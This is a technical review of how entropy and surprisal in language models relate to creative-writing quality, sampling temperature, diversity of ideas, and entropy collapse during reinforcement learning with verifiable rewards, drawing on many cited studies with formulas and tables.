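Sui also tested whether surprisal correlates with quality, using a reward model that other researchers had trained on experts' preferences between pieces of writing. The average correlation was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, so surprisal accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality. The correlation was close to zero for the *New Yorker* stories.

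In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, the scores for human text rose with surprisal and then fell, peaking at about two standard deviations above the average. For model text, the peak was at about 1.5 standard deviations. Sui suggests aiming for this "sweet spot" when sampling from a model.

It would be premature to rely on the location of the peak. In human text, these curves appeared only in the workshop stories, and allowing for a curve explained less than 1% more of the variation. Few sentences lie two standard deviations above the average, so the data provide little evidence of what happens beyond that point. The reward model scored passages of 150 to 400 words, while surprisal was measured only on the last sentence. This mismatch could hide a stronger link, but it doesn't make the peak's location more reliable.

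Expert readers give more direct evidence. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to read passages by *New Yorker* authors and by language models. The writers made 8,618 judgments of whether individual expressions made sense on their own, fitted their context and were novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

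The researchers compared these judgments with n-gram novelty, a measure of how rare a sequence of words is in a large body of text, in this case the models' training data, which contain trillions of tokens. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the data and checked how often the word follows it. The result is a form of surprisal computed from counts rather than by a neural network.

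An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. Yet the writers judged only about 9% of expressions in the most novel quarter to be creative. They marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so even a useful predictor would produce many false positives. But the measure also missed many creative expressions, a quarter of which had below-average n-gram novelty. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words to describe an emotionally distant partner.

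GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very rare wording that a writer judged didn't fit the passage. In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no measurable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation increase in novelty reduced the odds of fitting by about 38%. Making wording more unusual may therefore harm fit more in a model's writing than in a skilled writer's.

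Unusual wording is even less useful for judging whole stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 written by language models. Stories with higher perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, received slightly lower ratings on almost every quality. The strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness. The Creativity Index, based largely on n-gram novelty, correlated only weakly with rated creativity (0.07).

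The results differ partly because the studies used different kinds of text. A writer and an editor have approved any unusual phrase in an edited *New Yorker* story, while high surprisal in a forum story may come from clumsy or confused writing. The unit of text also matters, because surprisal is a better indicator of whether a phrase is unusual than of whether a story is creative. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports moderate correlations between the surprisal of metaphorical words and people's ratings of their novelty, although the strength depended on the dataset and model size.

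### Temperature as a "creativity parameter"

Developers have often described temperature as the setting that makes a model more creative. In 2024, Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this with Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model now several generations old. They had it write a story at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Thirty-six non-experts then rated 31 stories on five-point scales. They judged novelty against the story the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

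Raising the temperature by 1 increased the novelty rating by 0.31 points and the incoherence rating by 0.24. Over the whole temperature range, novelty rose by about 0.6 points and incoherence by about 0.5. Temperature had no clear effect on how well the sentences connected or how typical the text was of a story. The experiment used one model and one prompt, and the raters agreed only moderately about novelty.

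Nik Khah and Bahreini found a worse trade-off with a smaller model, Zephyr-7B. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the surprisal of its stories, measured by a separate model, by 0.77 nats per token. The researchers read four pairs of stories without knowing which temperature had produced each one. They gave all four ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the high-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one high-temperature story, a river appears on a map, but in the next line it hasn't existed for centuries. The researchers also judged the ordinary story more creative in every pair.

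Four pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and stronger models may tolerate higher temperatures. But both experiments changed entropy directly, so they are better evidence about the effects of raising it than any correlation. Raising the temperature is useful for getting a few more varied drafts, but someone still has to read them.

### Breadth of ideas

Entropy works better as a measure of how many different ideas a model generates, if researchers compute it over meanings. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* tested this with MacGyver problems, which ask for unconventional uses of everyday objects. At each step of a solution, the researchers sampled ten possible next steps and calculated their semantic entropy, then added the most probable step to the solution.

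For 50 of these problems, three annotators compared three models in pairs. They saw five solutions from each model and chose the model with the broader and more varied ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority choice with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model in a pair won equally often, a kappa of 0.56 would mean that semantic entropy matched the majority choice in 78% of comparisons.

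The 0.56 figure therefore concerns which of two models has the wider range of ideas. It isn't a correlation with creativity ratings, and it doesn't measure whether any particular idea is original or works.

| Measure | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, following one solution | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy, averaged over five solutions | 0.48 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.49 |
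| Measures of overlapping or distinct words | 0.34–0.37 |

Semantic entropy was clearly better than guessing and probably better than counting words. Its lead over embeddings is uncertain, because with 150 comparisons each kappa has a margin of error of at least ±0.13, and the version that used five solutions did no better than embeddings.

In the same paper, semantic entropy correlated with the novelty of final solutions at 0.31 to 0.47 for MacGyver problems and 0.23 to 0.48 for story writing. The correlations for entropy over strings were positive for some models and negative for others. An appendix describes the novelty rankings as human, but the semantic entropy figures are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for a model judge. That judge had agreed well with people on a separate set of 30 solutions.

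A model can produce a wide range of ideas without producing any good ones. Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker model, had a semantic entropy of 2.19 on the MacGyver problems, the joint highest of 14 models, but its effectiveness score was 0.00. GPT-4o had a lower entropy, 2.08, and an effectiveness score of 0.21. The researchers argue that entropy measures exploration and not error because it is only weakly linked to success. The weak link does show that high entropy isn't simply a sign of failure on these tasks, but it also means that effectiveness has to be measured separately.

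The measure also had limited ability to distinguish the models, because they all scored near its maximum. Ten samples can have an entropy of at most 2.30 nats, and the 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19, or about seven to nine effective ideas out of ten. More samples per step would help distinguish models that all produce many ideas.

### Judging originality and quality

To measure useful breadth, researchers should compute semantic entropy over good answers only, much as Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured diversity only among valid ones. *Creative Priming* sets thresholds for both quality and deviation from the usual answer, so a model gets no credit for many versions of a cliché.

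Originality requires a comparison with what others have produced. N-gram novelty can show whether wording already exists in a body of text, but ideas need a different comparison. *QUIET* (2026), a test in which models fill gaps in stories, measures how far a model's answer is from the average answer of 12 models in an embedding space. It avoids token surprisal because surprisal mostly reflects how common the words are. However, an irrelevant answer can also be far from the average, and an idea that is new among models may be familiar to people. Researchers can use such a score to find answers that may be original, then have knowledgeable readers assess them.

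Expert readers remain the best standard for judging quality. Language models are cheaper judges, but their ratings can be badly wrong. In Tutone and colleagues' test, people rated the creativity of human and model-written stories about equally (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). A model judge gave every model-written story a 5, and its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.01).

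The wording of the question can matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked small models to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which text was "more creative", one fine-tuned model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time, and none of the five post-trained models reliably preferred the story. All five reliably preferred the story when asked which text was "better". The models had 7 billion parameters each, so larger models may not make this mistake.

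Model judges do better on narrower tasks. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick out the novel expressions in a passage. It matched the writers' choices much better than random selection, but far from perfectly. In a separate set of comparisons, expert writers tended to prefer the passages in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions. It was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, so it could help identify original phrases but not decide whether they fit. Anyone using a model to judge creative writing should first test it on scrambled stories, and then on a sample that expert readers have rated.

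## Why entropy falls during reinforcement learning and what changing it does

Reinforcement learning usually drives a model's output entropy towards zero by changing its weights, whereas raising the temperature changes the entropy without changing the weights. Many researchers treat this fall in entropy during training as a sign that the model has stopped exploring, and they try to prevent it, but others have improved models by making entropy fall faster.

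### How RLVR and GRPO work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly uses maths and coding problems. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy is the model's distribution over its next token. Each round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
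3. The software computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with the answer. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

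The software often makes several updates with the same batch of responses, so the model moves away from the version that wrote them. Clipping limits this. As Hao, Wang and colleagues set out in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The usual value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A token in a right response then gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong response gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

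### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in policy entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps, and more than 93% of each came in the first 800. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B drop from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

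Researchers worry about this fall in entropy, which they call entropy collapse, because a model that writes nearly the same response every time is unlikely to find a new solution. The responses it samples for each problem are also more often all right or all wrong, which leaves fewer problems to learn from.

### The covariance argument

Suppose that an update changes the logit of token $i$ by a small amount $\Delta z_i$. Because of the softmax, the token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, and its probability changes by about $p_i(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$, where the average weights each token by its probability. Putting this into the entropy formula gives, to first order,

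$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})\ln p_i = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p_i,\ \Delta z_i)$$

Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. It rises when the update favours unlikely tokens.

In plain policy gradient training, which has no clipping, a token's logit changes on average by $\eta\, p_i A_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_i$ is the token's advantage. The table shows these changes for an invented choice between three tokens, only one of which leads to the right answer. The learning rate is 0.1, far higher than in real training, to make the changes visible.

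| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Logit change if A is right | Logit change if C is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.046 | −0.023 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.031 | −0.007 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.015 | +0.030 |
| Covariance | | | +0.022 | −0.011 |

If A is right, the entropy falls from 0.80 nats to 0.78, and if C is right, it rises to 0.81. Policy entropy usually falls because a capable model's likely choices are right more often than its unlikely ones. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the curve of falling entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's most likely answer is more often right.

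The formula is only a guide because it treats the logits in each context as separate numbers. In a real model they all depend on the same weights, so an update in one context also changes the logits in others. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on what each token is compared with. To find the tokens that lower entropy most, Cui and colleagues compare each token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch. Hao and colleagues report that, across three models, this estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with the measured change in entropy at each token. Their own formula, which compares a token's surprisal with the entropy at its own position, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

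By that formula, a token counts as likely if its surprisal is below the entropy at its position. There are then four cases:

| | In a right response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The model samples likely tokens most often, so training on right responses should lower entropy and training on wrong ones should raise it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind of response at a time. The model's entropy was 0.015 when they left out tokens with negative advantages (those from wrong responses) and 0.88 when they left out tokens with positive advantages.

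*UloRL* (2025) describes a more selective test, which stopped training on tokens in right responses that already had a probability above 0.99. Entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. Each of these tokens should have only a tiny effect under the formula. But training still penalized equally likely tokens in wrong responses, with no rewards to balance the penalties, which probably explains much of the rise.

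### The claim that models trade entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one curve described the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $H$ in all their ordinary runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Accuracy rises linearly as $e^H$, the effective number of choices per token, falls. When only one choice is left, $H$ is zero and accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depended on the model and the training data, but three training algorithms gave the same curve. For the Qwen2.5 family, the first 36 training steps were enough to predict accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

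If models really do gain performance by losing entropy, a developer could forecast the final result of a run from its beginning, and extra computing power would improve performance very little once entropy had run out. Cui and colleagues conclude that developers who want to scale up reinforcement learning have to manage entropy.

The formula's good fit doesn't show that accuracy gains require entropy to fall. During an ordinary run, accuracy rises quickly and levels off while entropy falls quickly and levels off, so a simple curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Testing for such a requirement means changing entropy and measuring the effect on accuracy. Cui and colleagues limit the formula to runs without such interventions, and note that work with other models and training data has found different patterns.

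### Ways to keep entropy up

The oldest method is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the quantity that training maximises. The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. In tests by Cui and colleagues, 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other baselines. While entropy is below a target, an adaptive version applies the bonus and gradually increases its weight. Above the target, it applies no bonus.

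Another common method is to raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 never can, because it would need a probability of 1.08. Ordinary clipping therefore limits many of the updates that would raise entropy. Xu and colleagues measured this and found that tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have increased entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

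Newer methods choose tokens by their estimated effect on entropy. KL-Cov, by Cui and colleagues, penalises changes to the 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance. Xu and colleagues instead rescale all the updates in a batch. Let $D$ be the total estimated fall in entropy from one set of tokens and $U$ the total rise from the rest. They multiply the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, with

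$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero. The reported accuracy is better than that of ordinary GRPO for two base models on six mathematics benchmarks.

### Accuracy when entropy stays high

Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods by training one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same mathematics problems. In one run, they used the adaptive bonus to hold entropy near 0.37, its value before training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

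| Training method | Entropy | AIME 2024 | Average of five mathematics benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 6.3 |
| Raised upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 5.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.88 | 29.8 | 42.7 | 3.6 |

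The model learned as much mathematics when its entropy was maintained as when its entropy collapsed. A curve of the form used by Cui and colleagues, drawn through the untrained model and the ordinary GRPO run, would predict an average accuracy of about 25% at an entropy of 0.31, but the actual average was 45.4%. A model can therefore become more accurate without its entropy collapsing, even if entropy falls as accuracy rises when nobody intervenes.

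But higher entropy didn't clearly help either. The gain was 2.6 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and the average over five benchmarks hardly changed. Across the 19 versions that Jin and colleagues trained, entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while the mathematics average stayed between 42% and 46%. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to two to four lowered entropy from 0.12 to 0.02, while the average rose by less than a point.

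On code, which was not part of the training, the collapsed model did about twice as well as the high-entropy model. The difference nearly disappeared when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded (34.6% compared with 32.4%). The high-entropy model could evidently still write many of the programs, but less reliably. A single wrong token can break a program, so a sharper distribution may lead to fewer errors.

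Jin and colleagues also computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy for each benchmark. The correlations ranged from −0.89 for code to +0.63 for IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. The five mathematics benchmarks lay between −0.15 and +0.42. A developer therefore could not judge whether a model was good from its entropy alone, and would need to know the task even to guess whether higher entropy went with higher or lower accuracy.

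Entropy was more informative about response variety and overconfidence. Models with lower entropy gave less varied responses. They were also more overconfident, assigning higher probabilities to both right and wrong responses, with a smaller gap between the two. Lower entropy almost necessarily comes with higher probabilities, so the smaller gap is the stronger evidence. In intervention experiments, a bonus for high entropy reduced overconfidence, and a penalty for high entropy increased it.

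Results from larger models give more support for keeping entropy up. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with KL-Cov and 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 40.6% and 38.6%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused ability to explore. However, they found no relation between accuracy and the level at which they held entropy, so the benefit may come from changing which tokens the model learns from rather than from entropy itself.

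A method from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives a larger advantage to tokens at high-entropy positions, to encourage longer and deeper reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up entropy collapse, because updates at those positions change entropy the most. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, a method of this type had an entropy of 0.017, slightly below ordinary GRPO, and one of the highest average mathematics scores, 45.5%. It may well be a good training method, but it did not work by keeping entropy high.

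### Training a model to lower its own entropy

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models improved when trained to reduce their entropy, without any labelled answers. This training should have done harm if entropy collapse stops models from learning. One method rewarded responses for low token entropy, and another adjusted the weights directly to reduce it. The table compares these methods with GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, both trained with labelled answers. The coding tests used a different starting model.

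| Training method | Mathematics average (%) | Coding average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO, with answers | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, with answers | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Reward for low token entropy, no answers | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Direct reduction of token entropy, no answers | 40.2 | 22.8 |

Other researchers got similar results. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to minimise semantic entropy on unlabelled questions raised its mathematics score from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large gains from training on a single unlabelled problem, and attributes them to rearranging what the model already knew. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, repeats the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained on decontaminated data, so memorised test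 questions do not fully explain the gains.

Lowering entropy can raise accuracy because it moves probability towards the answers a model is already most likely to give. Suppose a model's most likely answer to one question is right and has a probability of 50%. On a second question, its most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 50%, while the right answer has 30%. Its average accuracy is 40%. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would get the first question right and the second wrong, for an average of 50%. Training that lowers entropy therefore raises accuracy when a model's most likely answers are right more often than its sampled ones. This is common for base models that reason step by step on mathematics, where wrong solutions often lead to many different answers.

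Minimising entropy therefore also reinforces repeated errors, and it should fail where a model's preferences are a poor guide. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Agarwal and colleagues report a mathematics average of 19.6% before training, 19.9% to 20.5% after minimising entropy, and 25.6% after RLOO with answers. On a test of predicting an individual's values, Qwen2.5-7B's score hardly changed, from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

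### When the gains reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained for longer. They rewarded several Qwen base models for low token entropy, high probability of the whole response or a related measure of certainty. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce policy entropy. Accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving. Several of the most impressive results also come from that family, so they are a poor guide to other models.

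Agarwal and colleagues avoided the decline by stopping their reinforcement learning runs early, using a validation set to decide when. This is sensible, but a developer with no labelled answers would not know when to stop.

According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning itself improved only a little. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step. Models that were already instruction-tuned gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to these models' lower starting entropy, and support that explanation with tests on models that blend the weights of a base model and its tuned version. But the blends also differ in how well they follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of instruction following.

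By contrast, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several families of tuned models. It reports the largest gains for models that initially scored near zero because they often failed to follow instructions.

These later declines are further evidence against the idea that models gain accuracy by losing entropy. If they did, losing more entropy should not make them less accurate than when they started.

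### Raising entropy also works, for a while

The opposite intervention, rewarding higher entropy, can produce the same early improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes models trained on one problem with only an entropy bonus and no reward for solving it.

| Model | MATH500 before (%) | MATH500 after (%) | Training steps |
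|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 63.4 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 47.8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 57.2 | 4 |

Wang repeated the first experiment with the original code in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, and accuracy rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. These gains don't last either. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on the bonus alone never converges and eventually ruins the model.

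The most likely explanation is that both interventions fix the same superficial faults. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered one algebra problem by writing "Highlight" over and over, without a final answer. Almost any small disturbance could stop this kind of repetition and reveal ability the model already had. Training the same model towards a wrong answer that it could never guess raised its accuracy to 64.4%, about as much as the entropy bonus did. Nobody has yet shown that this explanation accounts for all of the gain, and it wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math keeps improving when its entropy falls.

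An early rise in accuracy after a change in entropy is therefore weak evidence that the change was in the right direction. Researchers who propose a method that changes entropy should compare it with one that moves entropy the other way, test it on models outside the Qwen family, and train well past the first 20 steps. Policy entropy is still worth recording during a run, because a collapse is a warning sign of repetitive and overconfident responses. It is a poor target in itself, since models have reached the same accuracy at very different levels of entropy.

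## Whether policy entropy measures exploration

Exploration in reinforcement learning means trying strategies that could lead to successes the model doesn't yet reach. Suppose a model has always counted the handshakes among ten people by adding 9 + 8 + 7 and so on. Its policy entropy would rise if it sometimes tried 10 × 9 ÷ 2 instead, sometimes wrote "so" instead of "thus", or made a different arithmetic slip each time, but only trying the new method would be exploration.

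Many researchers still treat entropy and exploration as the same thing. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, write that entropy "measures exploration capability". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls entropy "the single most useful diagnostic". Jin and colleagues found that models reached similar accuracy at very different entropies, but this doesn't settle whether entropy measures exploration, because a model could explore more without becoming more accurate on average.

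### What a fall in entropy can consist of

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split sequence entropy according to whether the response earns the reward. Let $Y$ be the complete response to a problem and $R$ its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The joint entropy of the two can be written in two ways:

$$H(Y) + H(R\mid Y) = H(Y,R) = H(R) + H(Y\mid R)$$

The checking program always gives the same response the same reward, so $H(R\mid Y)$ is zero. If $p_+$ is the chance of a right answer and $p_-$ the chance of a wrong one, then

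$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+H(Y\mid R=1) + p_-H(Y\mid R=0)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, which is at most 0.69 nats. The second comes from variety among right responses and the third from variety among wrong ones.

Suppose that a problem has four equally likely correct solutions and 64 equally likely wrong ones, and that the model is right 20% of the time. Its entropy is

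$$0.50 + 0.2\ln 4 + 0.8\ln 64 = 4.10 \text{ nats}$$

Wrong solutions account for 3.33 of the 4.10 nats. The table shows three things that training could do to this model.

| Model | Success rate | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 4 | 64 | 4.10 |
| More successes, every correct solution kept | 80% | 4 | 64 | 2.44 |
| No more successes, fewer kinds of error | 20% | 4 | 8 | 2.44 |
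| More successes, one correct solution kept | 80% | 1 | 64 | 1.33 |

When success rises from 20% to 80%, entropy falls by 1.66 nats, although the model has lost no correct solution. Entropy falls by the same amount if success stays at 20% and the model repeats its errors more. Training has narrowed the model's useful options only in the case where three of the four correct solutions disappear, and entropy then falls to 1.33 nats. Entropy can also rise for a bad reason. If the untrained model doubled its number of wrong solutions to 128, entropy would rise by 0.55 nats.

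Correct responses vary in both strategy and wording. Wording probably contributes much more of this variety, since four equally likely strategies would account for only 1.39 of the roughly 41 nats of entropy in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B's mathematics responses.

Training software usually logs token entropy, which splits in a similar way but without the first term:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p_+H_{\text{tok},+} + p_-H_{\text{tok},-}$$

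The two terms on the right are the average token entropies of correct and incorrect responses. If incorrect responses average 0.6 nats per token and correct ones 0.3, the logged entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.36 as success rises from 20% to 80%, even if nothing changes within either group.

### Six training objectives compared

Yu, Li and Wu tested how entropy relates to performance by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six versions of RLVR on the same 8,000 problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right. The last two columns give the effective number of correct strategies as a share of the number before training. A language model grouped the solutions by strategy, and the researchers checked its groupings against human judgments.

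| Training method | Accuracy, 3B (%) | Accuracy, 7B (%) | Pass@64, 3B (%) | Pass@64, 7B (%) | Strategies kept, 3B (%) | Strategies kept, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 36.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 77.2 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 72.8 | 93.2 | – | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 68.6 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
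| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 73.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 71.0 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

GTPO, a GRPO variant that limits growth in entropy, brought token entropy close to zero early in training but still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, close to ordinary GRPO's scores. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and did slightly worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that ranking the methods by entropy doesn't consistently rank them by accuracy.

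The study has one run per method, one model family and no model above 7 billion parameters. Its average over five benchmarks is also noisy because two of them have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either moves the average by 0.67 points. Different methods came first at the two model sizes, which could partly be chance. The GTPO result is more reliable because it comes from 500 problems and agrees with Jin and colleagues' comparison.

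But GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Its near-zero entropy went with a narrower range of solutions, even though average accuracy held up. Yu and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the number of strategies a method kept and its pass@64 (0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B), but the samples are small and GTPO's low scores contribute a lot to the correlation. EP-GRPO kept the most strategies at both sizes but was not the most accurate at either.

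The study also supports the concern about wrong responses. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all twelve trained models. Differences in question difficulty could explain this, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 40 to 57 questions per model that had at least eight failed and eight successful attempts. The difference remained in all twelve models and was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models, which had almost no entropy left to compare. Part of the usual fall in entropy during training therefore probably comes from models failing less often.

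*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) applies the same distinction to training. It calls entropy in successful attempts productive and entropy in failed attempts noisy, and argues that training should sustain the first and prune the second, which a single target for average entropy can't do.

### Matching entropy by raising the temperature

If entropy measured exploration, two otherwise similar models with equal entropy should find about the same number of solutions over repeated attempts. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment* with agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal.

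Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 50,000 recorded sessions. One copy learned to predict only the agent's reasoning and commands, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's replies. Both then went through the same GRPO training. The second copy retained more entropy, and in 16 attempts per task it solved 24 of 89 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the first copy.

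The researchers then raised the first copy's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which gave it the same token entropy as the second. It solved no additional tasks, and its pass@k scores for one, four, eight and 16 attempts changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Another method, which made the model predict the terminal's replies during reinforcement learning too, produced the highest entropy but solved only 22 or 23 tasks, depending on the starting model.

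The difference may come from where in a command the entropy occurs. Both copies had about the same entropy over the first few tokens, but the second had more later on, where a command specifies options and file paths. One task that only this copy solved required starting a virtual machine, which it did by changing the launch settings one at a time until the memory configuration worked. By contrast, a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including places where only one token is right.

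The experiment is well designed, but its result is small. The 3.4-point gap at 16 attempts has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could be chance, and the change in temperature was slight. The experiment does show that Zhang and colleagues could match the entropy without matching the successes.

### Forking tokens

The best evidence for entropy as a measure of exploration concerns individual tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top fifth, which the researchers call forking tokens, were above 0.67. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "since", which often begin a new step or change its direction. The lowest were mostly word endings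 and pieces of code or formulas.

They tested the idea by giving forking tokens a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at the forks gave much better results.

They then trained models using only the updates from forking tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-14B's by 5.2 and 4.8. Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Using the top 10% or 50% instead of the top 20% also lowered both entropy and accuracy.

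These interventions show that high-entropy positions matter more for learning than other positions, but not that the choices made there are between strategies.

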